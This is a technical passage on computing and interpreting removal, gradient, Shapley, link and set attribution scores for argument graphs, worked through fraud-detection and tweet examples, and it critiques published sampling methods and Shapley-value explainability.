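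A dialogue can include those numbers, as TalkToModel's answers did. Even the film agent's replies indicate degree. In the example Yin and colleagues quote, the acting was "really great" and the writing only "a little poor". Their objection applies to their own café dialogue, but not to every conversation about an argument graph.

Here is an answer for the original café graph that does rank the reasons: "The reply that helped most was 'yeah terrible', which counted three times as much as 'pretty sure it was'. The objection 'all reports say 13' counted slightly more than either." It is about as long as the answers in the original dialogue. For the altered graph, the program would have to swap the two supporting tweets, so this answer passes the test that the original failed. (Whether a language model can be trusted to word such answers is a separate problem.)

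This may be enough for many users if they want only one or two causes, as Miller found people usually do. But that finding is about everyday explanations, and a customer preparing an appeal may want more.

The program also has to choose which reasons are eligible for the top two. In the fraud graph, the two arguments whose deletion would change the topic argument most are "It is not a fraud case" and "It is a fraud case". Naming them would accurately answer "which reasons mattered most?", but the answer would be useless. The program would do better to rank only the 27 arguments at the bottom of the graph, which include facts that a customer could dispute.

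So the limit comes from explanations that use only the graph's structure, not from conversation itself. A fraud team can check its own system for this fault before any customer uses it. The team can change a few base scores so that a different reason matters most but the verdict stays the same, then ask the system again which reason mattered most. If the answer is the same as before, it was not based on the scores.

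## Computing how much each reason counted

To rank the reasons for a decision, a program needs a number for each one, and there are several ways to calculate it. *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Kampik, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) compares removal, gradient and Shapley scores, along with a variant of the removal score. These scores measure different things, so a program that uses the wrong one can give a customer a number that is correct but misleading.

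### Three scores and the questions they answer

The *removal score* compares the full graph with the same graph after one argument has been deleted:

removal score of X = topic's strength − topic's strength without X

A positive score means X raised the topic argument's strength. This score is useful to a customer who wants to know what would happen if they got a reason struck out.

The *gradient score* measures how sensitive the topic argument is to X's base score:

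gradient score of X = change in topic's strength ÷ change in X's base score, for a change close to zero

If the score is 0.4, raising X's base score by 0.01 raises the topic's strength by about 0.004. These scores are most useful to the people who set the base scores, because they show which base scores most need to be right.

The *Shapley score* comes from game theory. In 1951, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members according to what each contributed. For an argument graph, we start with the topic argument alone and add the other arguments one at a time, noting how much the topic's strength changes when X arrives. The change depends on which arguments are already there, so we average it over every possible order. If there are n arguments besides the topic, the formula is

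Shapley score of X = sum, over every set S of the other arguments, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ topic's strength with S and X − topic's strength with S ]

Here |S| is the number of arguments in S, and n! is the number of ways to order n arguments. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the arguments in S come before X. The Shapley score suits someone who wants to divide up the whole difference between the topic's base score and its final strength.

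Kampik and colleagues illustrate the scores with three arguments, each with a base score of 0.5. They label the arguments with letters, and the wording here is invented. The topic is "this payment is genuine". "The delivery address is suspicious" attacks it, and "the address was added today" supports that attacker. Under DF-QuAD, the suspicious-address argument has a strength of 0.75, which lowers the topic's strength from 0.5 to 0.125.

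| Argument | Removal | Gradient | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The delivery address is suspicious" | −0.375 | −0.25 | −0.3125 |
| "The address was added today" | −0.125 | −0.25 | −0.0625 |

Removal gives the suspicious address three times as much weight as the date it was added. The Shapley score gives it five times as much, and the gradient score gives the two equal weight.

We can check the Shapley scores by hand because the suspicious address and the date can be added in only two orders. If the address comes first, it lowers the topic's strength from 0.5 to 0.25. If it comes second, the topic is still at 0.5, because the date has no effect until the argument it supports is present, and adding the address lowers it to 0.125. The address's score is the average of these two changes, −0.25 and −0.375, which is −0.3125.

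The removal score for the suspicious address includes the effect of the support that argument gets from the date. To avoid this, Delobelle and Villata proposed the variant in 2019, which cuts the links into an argument before measuring the effect of deleting it. The suspicious address then scores −0.25 instead of −0.375. This fairly measures what the argument contributes by itself, but a customer can no longer use the score to predict what would happen if they got the argument struck out.

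### The café tweets by hand

We can calculate the gradient scores for the eight tweets about the café siege by hand. Tweet A's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (support total − attack total), so a change in either total changes A's strength by half as much. Suppose we raise one tweet's base score by a small amount, h.

- **C, "yeah terrible".** Nothing points to C, so its strength also rises by h. The support total is 1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C), and B's strength is 0.25, so the total rises by 0.75h. A rises by half of that, 0.375h, and C's gradient score is 0.375.
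- **B, "pretty sure it was".** E's attack halves B, so B's strength rises by only 0.5h. C's strength is 0.5, so the support total rises by half of 0.5h, or 0.25h. A rises by 0.125h.
- **D, "all reports say 13".** F's attack takes away an eighth of D, so D's strength rises by 0.875h. D is A's only attacker, so the attack total rises by the same amount, and A *falls* by 0.4375h.

Scoring tweets further from A takes more steps of the same kind. G and H reduce F's strength to a quarter of its base score, so raising that base score by h raises F's strength by 0.25h. This lowers D's strength by 0.125h, which raises A's by 0.0625h, so F's score is 0.0625.

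Yin and colleagues published the gradient scores below. Seven replies can form only 128 sets, so exact Shapley scores are also easy to calculate.

| Tweet | Gradient | Removal | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, "yeah terrible" | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.208 |
| B, "pretty sure it was" | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.146 |
| F, "this number is ridiculous" | 0.0625 | 0.03125 | 0.029 |
| G or H (each) | −0.0625 | −0.03125 | −0.013 |
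| E, "nonsense" | −0.125 | −0.0625 | −0.042 |
| D, "all reports say 13" | −0.4375 | −0.21875 | −0.221 |

All three scores rank the tweets in the same order, so a program that needs only a ranking could use any of them here. But C counts three times as much as B by the first two scores and only 1.4 times as much by the third. In the finished graph, E has already weakened B and C has already supplied most of the support. In many of the orders used to compute the Shapley score, B comes before E, C or both, and makes a bigger difference. A sentence such as "this reason counted three times as much as that one" is therefore incomplete unless the listener knows which score it is based on.

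The removal scores also add up to −0.0625, even though the replies together raised A by 0.09375. Anyone who totalled these scores would conclude that the replies had weakened the tweet. Shapley scores always add up to the combined change, which here is 0.09375.

### What a gradient score leaves out

A reason can have a large gradient score but little effect on the result. In the graph for *The Post*, the complaint about the writing has a score of −0.21, larger in size than the acting's 0.176. But the complaint's base score is only 0.02. Setting that to zero would raise the film's strength by 0.0042, while setting the acting's base score to zero would lower it by 0.0282. A program that ranked reasons by the size of their gradient scores would put the writing first, although it has the smallest effect of the five reasons.

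The obvious fix is to multiply each gradient score by the argument's base score. For the writing, this gives 0.21 × 0.02 = 0.0042, which is exactly the effect of setting its base score to zero. Yin and colleagues state that under DF-QuAD, the product always equals this effect if the argument has only one route to the topic.

This is not quite true. Take a topic argument with a base score of 0.8, one supporter of strength 0.5 and one attacker of strength 0.3. The topic's strength is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, and the supporter's gradient score is 0.2. Multiplying the supporter's strength by its gradient score gives a predicted loss of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if its base score drops to zero. But then only the attacker has any effect, so the topic's strength falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.56, a loss of 0.28.

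The prediction fails because the topic's score falls below its base score of 0.8. Above 0.8, DF-QuAD multiplies the difference between the totals by 0.2. Below 0.8, it multiplies the difference by 0.8, so each further change affects the score four times as much. The two multipliers are equal when the base score is 0.5, as it is for the café tweets, so the prediction doesn't fail there for this reason.

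Setting an argument's base score to zero can also have a different effect from deleting it. In the example of the suspicious address, an address argument with a base score of zero would still get a strength of 0.5 from its supporter. The topic's strength would then recover only to 0.25, but deleting the argument would bring it back to 0.5. A customer who proves that the address is fine has presumably removed the argument, so the program should delete it and recalculate.

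### Scores for links

An argument can affect the topic by more than one route, and a single score lumps the routes together. In their paper on attacks and supports, Yin and colleagues instead score the links between arguments. They use the Shapley score again, with links as the team members. All the arguments stay in the graph, and we add the links in every possible order.

The paper's running example has the same structure as the earlier case of the customer who had just moved abroad. When every base score is 0.5, the fraud argument has a strength of about 0.805.

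| Link | Score |
|---|---|
| Suspicious address supports fraud | 0.169 |
| Suspicious phone number supports fraud | 0.169 |
| Move abroad attacks the address argument | −0.032 |
| Move abroad attacks the phone argument | −0.032 |
| Missing bank record attacks the move | 0.031 |

The five scores add up to 0.305, the rise from 0.5 to 0.805. They show that the move weakened the other two arguments equally, and that the bank record offset about half of the total damage.

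The advantage is clearer when a reason strengthens the conclusion by some routes and weakens it by others. In the film example, a review praises an actor and a director but undermines a point about the genre. The film's strength is 0.951 with the review and would be 0.55 without it, so the review has a removal score of about 0.40 and looks like a plain endorsement. Its three links score 0.198 for supporting the claim about the actor, 0.0135 for supporting the claim about the director, and −0.012 for attacking the point about the genre. A studio could learn what the critic held against the film from the negative link score, but not from the removal score.

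Link scores are easy to misread, as an example from Yin and colleagues shows. They asked ChatGPT to write a small graph about the claim that children can easily learn a foreign language well. One argument, that children lack the necessary cognitive maturity, attacks this claim directly and also attacks a supporting argument, that children immersed in a language early learn it better. The direct attack has a score of −0.108. For the route through the supporting argument, the paper adds the scores of the two links, gets 0.088, and concludes that this route contributes positively to the claim.

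But an argument can't help a claim by attacking one of its supporters. The total is positive only because the second link, from early immersion to the claim, includes the weight that early immersion has by itself, which doesn't come from the argument about maturity. Deleting the attack on early immersion raises the claim's strength from 0.902 to 0.913, so this route also lowers the claim's strength. Anyone using link scores should read them one at a time and not add them along a route.

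### The fraud graph

Yin and colleagues also scored all 47 links in the fraud graph, where the topic argument drops from 0.5 to 0.2544 and the system finds no fraud. The links divide as the arguments did, with 29 positive scores and 18 negative. The attack from "It is not a fraud case" has the largest score in magnitude, about −0.456. The support from the lower argument also worded "It is a fraud case" has the largest positive score, about 0.26. Some links have scores smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude.

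Links near the topic score highest partly because everything below them depends on them. When the attack from "It is not a fraud case" is missing, the six grounds for denying fraud can't affect the topic either. A high score for such a link doesn't mean the general claim at its start is strong evidence.

The scores for the 27 arguments at the bottom of the graph are more useful to a customer. The six grounds for denying fraud, such as "The suspect fell into negligence", have published scores between −0.0132 and −0.0164. The next largest score in size is −0.0023, for "The case is different from common fraud". The other 20 scores are all between −0.0005 and 0.0005. A customer or investigator could dispute any one of those 20 facts without making a noticeable difference, but a conversation that listed them all would not show this.

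### Estimating scores by sampling

To get the exact score of one link from the formula, a program has to consider every set of the other 46 links, which comes to about 70 trillion sets. Yin and colleagues therefore estimate the scores. For each link, their program

1. draws a random set of the other links,
2. calculates the topic's strength with that set, then again with the chosen link added,
3. records the difference, and
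4. repeats this 1,000 times and takes the average.

For the fraud graph, this needs 94,000 strength calculations, which is easy for a computer.

The first step should produce sets of every size equally often, because the Shapley formula gives each size the same total weight. The simplest way to do this is to shuffle all the links and take the ones that come before the chosen link. Flipping a coin for each link would give different results, because with 46 links, about 97% of the sets would have between 16 and 30 links, and very small or large sets would almost never appear.

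The paper's text describes the right weights, but its pseudocode specifies only a "random sample", and the published scores fit a method that includes each link by coin flip. We can calculate the correct score by hand for the attack from "It is not a fraud case", a claim with six supporting arguments. If we shuffle the links, the number of those supports that come before the attack is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 6. The claim's strength in those seven cases is 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375, 0.969, 0.984 and 0.992, which averages 0.858. The attack lowers the topic's strength by half the claim's strength, so its correct score is −0.429.

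With coin flips, about three of the six supports are usually present. The claim's average strength is then 0.911 and the score is −0.4555. Yin and colleagues report −0.456 in the main text and −0.455 in the appendix. The gap between these figures and −0.429 is about ten times the typical error of 1,000 correct draws, so chance does not plausibly explain it.

The correct scores for the six supports are about −0.011 each, so the published ones are too large as well. With the correct scores, the case for denying fraud still outweighs everything else. But the 47 published scores add up to −0.262, and they should add up to −0.2456, the change in the topic's strength. This check takes a second, and a fraud team should do it whenever it uses Shapley scores.

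The paper's own tests could not have revealed the problem. They show that the estimates converge within a few hundred samples, even on graphs with more than a thousand links, but estimates based on the wrong draws also converge, to the wrong number.

A program can also take one shuffled order, add all 47 links in turn and note how much each one changes the topic's strength. This gives one sample for every link from 48 strength calculations instead of 94. The 47 changes always add up to the full change in strength, so the averages over many shuffles do too.

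### When sampled scores are too close to rank

Even correct sampling leaves some random error, and the fraud graph shows roughly how large it is. The six grounds for denying fraud have the same influence, so their true scores are identical, but their published scores differ by up to 24%. "The suspect is under the age of criminal responsibility" comes first at −0.0164, and "The suspect has no capacity of criminal responsibility" comes last at −0.0132. Someone relying on this ranking would think that the first ground counted more than the last.

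The problem is worse at the bottom of the longest chains. The three facts that support "The basic facts of fabrication stand" are also interchangeable.

| Supporting fact | Published score |
|---|---|
| "The suspect faked official materials" | 0.000016 |
| "The transaction was at variance with business logic" | 0.000026 |
| "The suspect faked official identity" | 0.000035 |

Chance alone explains why faking an identity scored more than twice as high as faking materials. Each of the three facts can affect the topic only when all five links above it are in the set. With coin flips, that happens in one draw out of 32, so each score comes from about 31 useful draws out of 1,000. With shuffling, the chosen link comes after the other five in one order out of six, which gives about 167 useful draws.

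The main text and the appendix differ on which positive link matters least. The main text lists the link from "The victim belongs to a gullible group", while the appendix lists the link from "The suspect faked official materials". The two sets of figures presumably come from separate runs of the program.

More samples reduce the error, but slowly. Halving it takes four times as many samples, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. It is usually better to report two reasons as tied when their scores differ by less than the estimated error, which a program can calculate from the spread of its samples. If two reasons are interchangeable in the graph, the program should give both the average of their scores.

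Because this graph is a tree and all its base scores are 0.5, a program can get exact scores without sampling. It can average each branch separately, as in the calculation above, instead of going through trillions of sets. This shortcut would not work on most graphs whose arguments share premises.

### Graphs with loops

All the scores so far have come from graphs without loops. *Applying Attribution Explanations in Truth-Discovery Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and Toni, 2024) tests removal and Shapley scores on a graph with many loops. In it, eleven sources make six claims about the year, place and theme of an exhibition. A source and its claim support each other, since a trustworthy source makes a claim more believable and a believable claim makes its source more trustworthy. Contradictory claims attack each other. Sources have a base score of 0.5 and claims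 have a base score of 0, so no claim is believed without evidence.

The topic argument is the claim that the theme was art, which four sources report. The graph has 17 arguments and 32 links, again too many for exact Shapley scores, so the researchers used the same sampling program with 1,000 samples.

| Argument | Removal | Shapley (sampled) |
|---|---|---|
| Source 7 | 0.084 | 0.285 |
| Source 8 | 0.067 | 0.256 |
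| Source 9 | 0.067 | 0.259 |
| Source 10 | 0.067 | 0.258 |
| Next largest positive score | 0.007 | 0.021 |

Both methods pick out the four sources that made the claim, and both rank source 7 first. Source 7 and another source both reported that the exhibition took place in 1962. This agreement makes source 7 more credible, which strengthens the claim about the theme. Scores can reveal this kind of indirect support, which few people would notice by looking at the graph.

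The smaller scores are much less reliable. Sources 8, 9 and 10 are interchangeable, and their removal scores are equal, but sampling ranks them 9, 10, 8 when the program scores arguments and 10, 8, 9 when it scores their links to the claim. Three other interchangeable sources back a rival date. The sampled scores for their links to it are tiny, but one is positive and two are negative. Yin and colleagues noticed that signs near zero were unstable and left those scores out of their diagrams. They consider this harmless because the influence is negligible. That is reasonable for a diagram, but a program that turned every score into a sentence would produce text saying that one of the three sources had helped the claim and the other two had hurt it.

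The sampled argument scores also add up to 1.06. Exact scores could not add up to more than 1, because the claim started at 0 and no strength can exceed 1. Chance may account for some of the excess, but the same sampling program produced the fraud scores, and the same fault could easily have affected these scores too.

Loops cause two further complications. First, links that lead away from the topic can have scores, because the topic supports its sources and they support it in return. The support from the claim to source 7 has a removal score of 0.023, so part of the claim's strength comes from its own influence on that source. Second, the strengths may never settle, though the researchers chose an example where they did. A team using its own graph has to check that the strengths settle in the full graph and in every smaller graph that the scoring method creates by deleting something.

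Yin and colleagues didn't test gradient scores on this graph. In their earlier paper on the café tweets, they wrote that extending those scores to graphs with loops would not be straightforward, for the same reason.

### What each score guarantees

Kampik and colleagues turned the intuitions behind the scores into formal principles and checked which scores satisfy them on every graph without loops. They did this for five strength rules, including DF-QuAD and Quadratic Energy. No score satisfies all the principles.

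| Principle | Removal | Gradient | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| An argument with no route to the topic scores zero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The scores add up to the topic's change from its base score | No | No | Yes |
| If the topic's strength has changed, at least one score is not zero | Not under DF-QuAD | Not under DF-QuAD | Yes |
| The score equals the effect of deleting the argument | Yes | No | No |
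| The score matches the effect of a slight change in base score | No | Yes | No |

"No" in the table means that the principle fails on at least one graph. The café tweets satisfy some of the principles marked "No" because each reply has only one route to A. Most failures occur when reasons interact, for example when either of two attackers would be enough on its own.

Several of the "yes" entries are true by definition. A removal score, for instance, is defined as the effect of deleting an argument, so it always matches that effect. The table still shows what a team gives up with each choice. A team that wants its scores to add up can't also rely on them to predict what happens when a customer gets one reason struck out. Under DF-QuAD, a Shapley score can even have the wrong sign for that purpose. In one of Kampik and colleagues' examples, an argument has a positive Shapley score of 0.002,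 although deleting it would raise the topic's strength by 0.011.

The methods differ even more in computing time than in their guarantees. On a graph without loops, a program can compute all the gradient scores by working backwards from the topic, in time proportional to the size of the graph. Removal scores for the fraud graph take 48 strength calculations, one for the full graph and one for each deletion. The time needed for exact Shapley scores doubles with every added argument or link unless the graph has a convenient shape, and sampled Shapley scores take tens of thousands of calculations.

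### Choosing a score

The choice should follow from what the person asking intends to do with the answer.

| What they want to know | Score to use | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if I get this reason struck out? | Removal | Don't add the scores up |
| Which base score should we check most carefully? | Gradient | It describes small changes only |
| How much of the result is due to each reason? | Shapley | Check the total, and report near-equal scores as ties |
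| By which route did this reason help or hurt? | Link scores | Read them one link at a time |

Removal is usually the best choice for explaining a blocked payment to a customer. It is exact and takes little computation. It also gives the strength the topic would have without the reason, so the program can show whether the payment would have gone through. Removal is also the safest starting point for a graph with loops, as long as the strengths settle after each deletion.

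A fraud team reviewing its own system has more use for gradient and Shapley scores. It can calculate gradient scores for every decision with almost no extra computation and look for base scores that could change a verdict if they were slightly wrong. Shapley scores take more computation, but they are worth it when the team has to account for the whole result, such as in a report to a regulator that lists what each reason contributed.

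## Scoring reasons that interact

Removal, gradient and Shapley scores each assign a single number to a reason. This works well when reasons act independently, but the effect of one reason often depends on which others are present. A correct score can then mislead a customer about what would help.

### Reasons that back each other up

Suppose "this payment is fraudulent" has a base score of 0.5, and the system blocks a payment when the claim's final strength is above 0.7. Two arguments support the claim, each with a strength of 0.9: "the bank lists this card as stolen" and "the cardholder denies placing the order". DF-QuAD combines them into a support total of 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, which raises the claim's strength to 0.995.

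| Question | Answer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What if the customer disproves one reason? | The strength falls by 0.045, to 0.95 | Removal score |
| What if the customer disproves both? | It falls by 0.495, to 0.5 | Deleting both and recalculating |
| What if one base score is 0.01 too high? | The strength is about 0.0005 too high | Gradient score, 0.05 |
| How much of the rise is due to each reason? | 0.2475 | Shapley score |

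Each reason's Shapley score is 0.2475, the average of its effect when added first (0.45) and its effect when added second (0.045). Although this divides the credit fairly, neither reason ever changes the fraud score by 0.2475. A customer may expect the score to fall by that much after disproving one reason, but it will fall by only 0.045 if the other reason still stands.

The removal scores are misleading in a different way. If both supporters had a strength of only 0.1, the claim's strength would be 0.595, and deleting either one would again lower it by 0.045. A bar chart of removal scores would therefore look the same for two nearly conclusive reasons as for two weak ones. Deleting both reasons would distinguish the cases, lowering the claim's strength by 0.495 if they are nearly conclusive and by 0.095 if they are weak.

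Reasons like these are *redundant*, meaning their joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Reasons show *synergy* when their joint effect is larger than that sum. In the earlier example, the suspicious address and the date it was added show synergy, because the date has no effect alone but adds to the effect of the address.

Redundancy decides the outcome in the 48-argument fraud graph. Six grounds, such as the suspect's age, support "It is not a fraud case", and each has a removal score of only −0.0039. Here is what happens if an investigator disproves them one by one.

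| Grounds disproved | Strength of the topic argument |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.258 |
| 2 | 0.266 |
| 3 | 0.282 |
| 4 | 0.313 |
| 5 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 0.5005 |

The system opens an investigation when the topic's value is above 0.5, so the decision reverses only if all six grounds are disproved. Their removal scores total −0.023, less than a tenth of their joint effect of −0.246. Testing pairs would not have revealed the joint effect, since disproving two grounds raises the topic's value by only 0.012. A program should therefore also test all the supporters, or all the attackers, of a claim as a group.

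### When a reason takes several routes

A single argument can also interact with itself if it reaches the topic by more than one route. Yin and colleagues give a counterexample with five arguments. The graph below reproduces their figures with an invented story.

The topic, "this payment is fraudulent", has a base score of 0.1. "The buyer is abroad" has a base score of 0.6 and supports three other arguments, which have base scores of 0 and so take on its strength. Two of them, "the order came from an unusual place" and "the order came at an unusual hour", support the claim of fraud. The third, "the buyer has a reason to shop differently", attacks that claim.

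| Base score of "the buyer is abroad" | Support total | Attack total | Strength of the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0.316 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.325 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.6 | 0.316 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.244 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The two supporters overlap, so their total rises quickly at first and then levels off, while the single attack rises steadily. When confidence in "the buyer is abroad" is 0.6, deleting that argument lowers the fraud score by 0.216, so by the removal score it counted towards fraud. The gradient score is −0.18, so slightly more confidence in the argument would count *against* fraud. Both scores are correct. The fraud score falls to 0.1 whether the customer proves they are abroad or at home.

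Kampik and colleagues give the reverse case, in which an argument's presence lowers the topic's strength from 0.5 to about 0.37, although slightly raising that argument's base score would increase the topic's strength. Because these two effects are opposite, no formula can give the argument a single score whose sign matches both.

Even when the scores have the right sign, they can rank arguments wrongly if an argument affects the topic by several routes. In another of Yin and colleagues' counterexamples, an argument D supports two supporters of the topic, and an argument E attacks the topic directly. All the base scores are 0.5 except E's, which is 0.15. Multiplying the gradient scores by the base scores gives 0.0625 for D and 0.075 for E, which ranks E first. But setting D's base score to zero changes the topic's strength by 0.094, more than the 0.075 change from setting E's to zero.

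Scores for links have the same problem. In their work on attacks and supports, Yin and colleagues prove that a link's Shapley score correctly predicts the direction of the change from removing the link if the link has only one route to the topic. With several routes, the prediction can fail.

Yin and colleagues call the failures of the gradient score "a feature, not a bug", because a faithful score must reflect what the strength rule does, and the rule guarantees only how direct attackers and supporters behave. This is a good defence of the score, but the person explaining the decision still has a number that predicts the wrong result for a customer who wants to disprove a reason.

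A program can find the arguments whose effect on the topic might change direction by counting the attacks on each route to the topic. If an argument's counts are all even or all odd, it always affects the topic's strength in the same direction. If some are even and others odd, the direction can reverse, so the program should calculate the topic's strength at several base scores, as in the table above, rather than just one.

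### Scoring a set of reasons

*Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2025) extends the scores from single arguments to sets. The removal score of a set is the topic's strength minus its strength after deleting the whole set. In the paper's opening example, which uses Quadratic Energy, two arguments each lower the topic's strength but together raise it.

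A buyer who changes her story shows how this is possible. The topic is "this payment is genuine", with a base score of 0.5. The buyer says that she placed the order herself, and later says that her son did. Each statement supports the claim with a strength of 0.8. But a third argument, "the buyer has given two different accounts", attacks the claim, and its strength is the product of the other two, 0.64. (DF-QuAD has no direct way to say "both", but two helper arguments that stand for missing statements can produce this product.)

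The support total is 0.96, so the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.96 − 0.64) = 0.66. Deleting either statement also removes the contradiction and raises the strength to 0.9, so each statement has a removal score of −0.24. Deleting both lowers the strength to 0.5, so the pair has a score of +0.16. A program that showed only the individual scores would report that each statement hurts the buyer, although she is better off making both than making neither.

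Naudot and colleagues check which principles the set scores satisfy under five strength rules. They test removal scores, Shapley scores and a gradient version, which gives a set the largest gradient score of any argument in it.

| Principle | Removal | Shapley | Largest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the topic's strength has changed, at least one set has a non-zero score | Yes | Yes | Not under DF-QuAD |
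| However we divide the arguments into sets, the scores add up to the total change | No | No | No |
| The score equals the effect of deleting the set | Yes | No | No |
| Two sets that push in the same direction still do so together | No | No | Yes |
| Adding an argument to a set never lowers the set's score | No | No | Yes |

The first row improves on scores for single arguments. Suppose two attackers of strength 1 lower a topic from 0.5 to 0 under DF-QuAD. Either alone would be enough, so each has a removal score of zero and neither seems to explain the fall. As a set, they score −0.5. Quadratic Energy reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In Naudot and colleagues' example, two attackers score −0.15 each, a total of −0.3, although the topic has fallen by 0.4.

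The "yes" entries for the largest gradient in the last two rows are less impressive than they look, because they follow from taking a maximum, which ignores every argument in the set except one. People can use this score to find which base score to raise for the greatest immediate effect, but it does not measure what the set contributed.

Shapley scores no longer add up, which is surprising because adding up is their main attraction. The method scores a set of two arguments by treating them as one player in the game. When it scores a third argument, it treats the first two as separate players, so the two scores come from different games. Naudot and colleagues' remedy is to divide all the arguments into groups first and then score every group in the same game. This also reduces computation. If a fraud team sorted its 47 arguments into five groups, exact scores would need only 32 strength calculations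 instead of about 140 trillion.

They illustrate the scores with a graph that combines a reviewer's comments on a scientific paper into a recommendation. The topic starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.495. Novelty has a removal score of 0.120, impact has −0.075, and the two together have 0.045, which is their sum. An editor who distrusts the reviewer's taste can see that ignoring both subjective judgements would lower the paper's score by 0.045.

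The separate scores for this pair add up to its set score because one reason supports the recommendation and the other attacks it. Novelty and appropriateness both support it, and their effects overlap. The published scores imply that each has a strength of 0.6. Deleting both would lower the recommendation's strength by 0.42, but their separate scores sum to only 0.24. An editor therefore needs a set score much more for novelty and appropriateness than for the first pair.

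### The dispute over Shapley scores

Researchers have also criticized Shapley scores in machine learning, where the scores explain a model's prediction by dividing it among the model's inputs, or features. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a feature irrelevant to a prediction can have a non-zero score and a relevant one can score zero. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which the feature with the largest score is irrelevant. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outscore relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

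These results depend on what "relevant" means. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one *irreducible* explanation, a set of facts that guarantees the prediction and contains no unnecessary facts.

Suppose a system blocks a payment if the card is stolen or the address is on a blacklist. In this case the card is stolen and the address is clean. The stolen card guarantees the block, so it is the only irreducible explanation, and the address is irrelevant. Assume that each problem occurs in half of all payments, independently of the other. The system then blocks 75% of payments. If we learn first that the address is clean, the chance of a block falls to 50%. If we already know that the card is stolen, learning about the address changes nothing. The address therefore has a Shapley score of −0.125, the average of −0.25 and 0, and the card has a score of 0.375.

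A defender of Shapley scores can reply that −0.125 is a sensible answer to a different question. Someone who knows nothing about the card should consider a block less likely after learning that the address is clean. The critics' definition also has a weakness, because it does not distinguish degrees of relevance. Under it, a fact that appears in one of a hundred irreducible explanations is as relevant as a fact that appears in all of them.

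The critics are still right about what the customer needs. Changing the address cannot release this payment, and the customer can't tell that from a Shapley score of −0.125. To find the facts that were enough for the decision, a program has to compute a sufficient set, as it did when shortening a dialogue.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) raises a broader objection to methods whose scores add up to the total change and that treat separate parts of a model separately. These include SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley scores. The paper proves that, for moderately complex models, such scores do not guarantee that a user can predict the effect of changing a feature better than by random guessing. Better guarantees need strong assumptions about the data or about how the model learned.

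The two supporters of strength 0.9 show why. Each has a Shapley score of 0.2475, the same score it would get under a rule that added 0.2475 for each reason. But deleting one reason lowers the result by 0.045 under the actual rule and by 0.2475 under the additive one, and someone who sees only the scores cannot tell which rule applies. The theorem is a serious problem for a user who has only the scores. It matters much less to a fraud team with an argument graph, because the team can make the change and recalculate.

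*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a third result, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once if the features carry overlapping information. Suppose two features are nearly interchangeable. One training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another run an equally good model that relies on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model changes between runs, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of them. The paper includes a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The solution is to leave the two features unranked. The paper also proposes DASH, a method that bases its scores on an ensemble of models instead of a single one.

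This result does not apply to a fixed argument graph, because there is only one model to be faithful to, but it may apply when a language model writes a new graph for each case. If one run gives more weight to the stolen card and the next to the cardholder's denial, a ranking of the two reflects the run more than the case. The team could generate the graph several times and report the two reasons as tied if their order keeps changing.

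People also object that different methods give different numbers, as the 0.045, 0.05 and 0.2475 above show. Kampik and colleagues recommend choosing a score by its purpose, but this answer is convincing only if people choose before they see the results. Otherwise, a company that wanted to play down an embarrassing reason could calculate all three scores and publish the smallest.

### Finding interactions among hundreds of inputs

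In a graph of 48 arguments, a program can delete each of the 1,081 pairs in turn. The longest of the parliamentary debates described earlier has 198 arguments, which gives 19,503 pairs and more than a million sets of three. Each calculation still takes little computation, but the search takes a lot when every test requires running a large language model again.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, address this problem for the words, sentences or image patches that a model receives as input. One earlier framework for scoring interactions does not scale beyond about 20 inputs. SPEX, which Kang and colleagues introduced in 2025, handles about 1,000, but even with 100 inputs it needs roughly 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions among up to five of them. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX. It works as follows:

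1. Hide random sets of words and run the model on each version of the text.
2. Train a set of small decision trees to predict the model's output from which words remain.
3. Read the interactions off the trees and keep the largest.

The shortcut works because the smaller sets within an important interaction usually matter too. If three words matter together, for example, pairs of those words usually do as well, and this kind of decision tree is good at learning such patterns. Butler and colleagues checked film reviews and captioned images, and found that when they removed one element from the largest interactions, more than 80% of the resulting sets were also among the largest. About 200 interactions described the model's behaviour on one input nearly as well as the full set.

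Across four datasets, including film reviews of 256 to 512 words, ProxySPEX predicted the model's output 15% to 25% more faithfully than a method that gives each input a single score. The simpler method stopped improving with more data, while ProxySPEX continued to improve. Hiding the inputs that ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20% more than hiding those the simpler method selected.

Butler and colleagues did not use SHAP for this comparison because its scores had predicted the output worse than always guessing the average in earlier tests. But the test is harsh, because random hiding usually removes about half of the words and SHAP scores are not designed to predict the effect of such large changes. A customer normally disputes one or two reasons, so a fraud team should test any interaction method by deleting only one or two.

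### Evidence that cannot be added up

Interactions are just as common in Bayesian networks, another kind of decision graph. A Bayesian network links uncertain facts and stores the probability of each fact given the ones that directly influence it. When a doctor enters a test result, the program updates the probabilities of the possible diseases.

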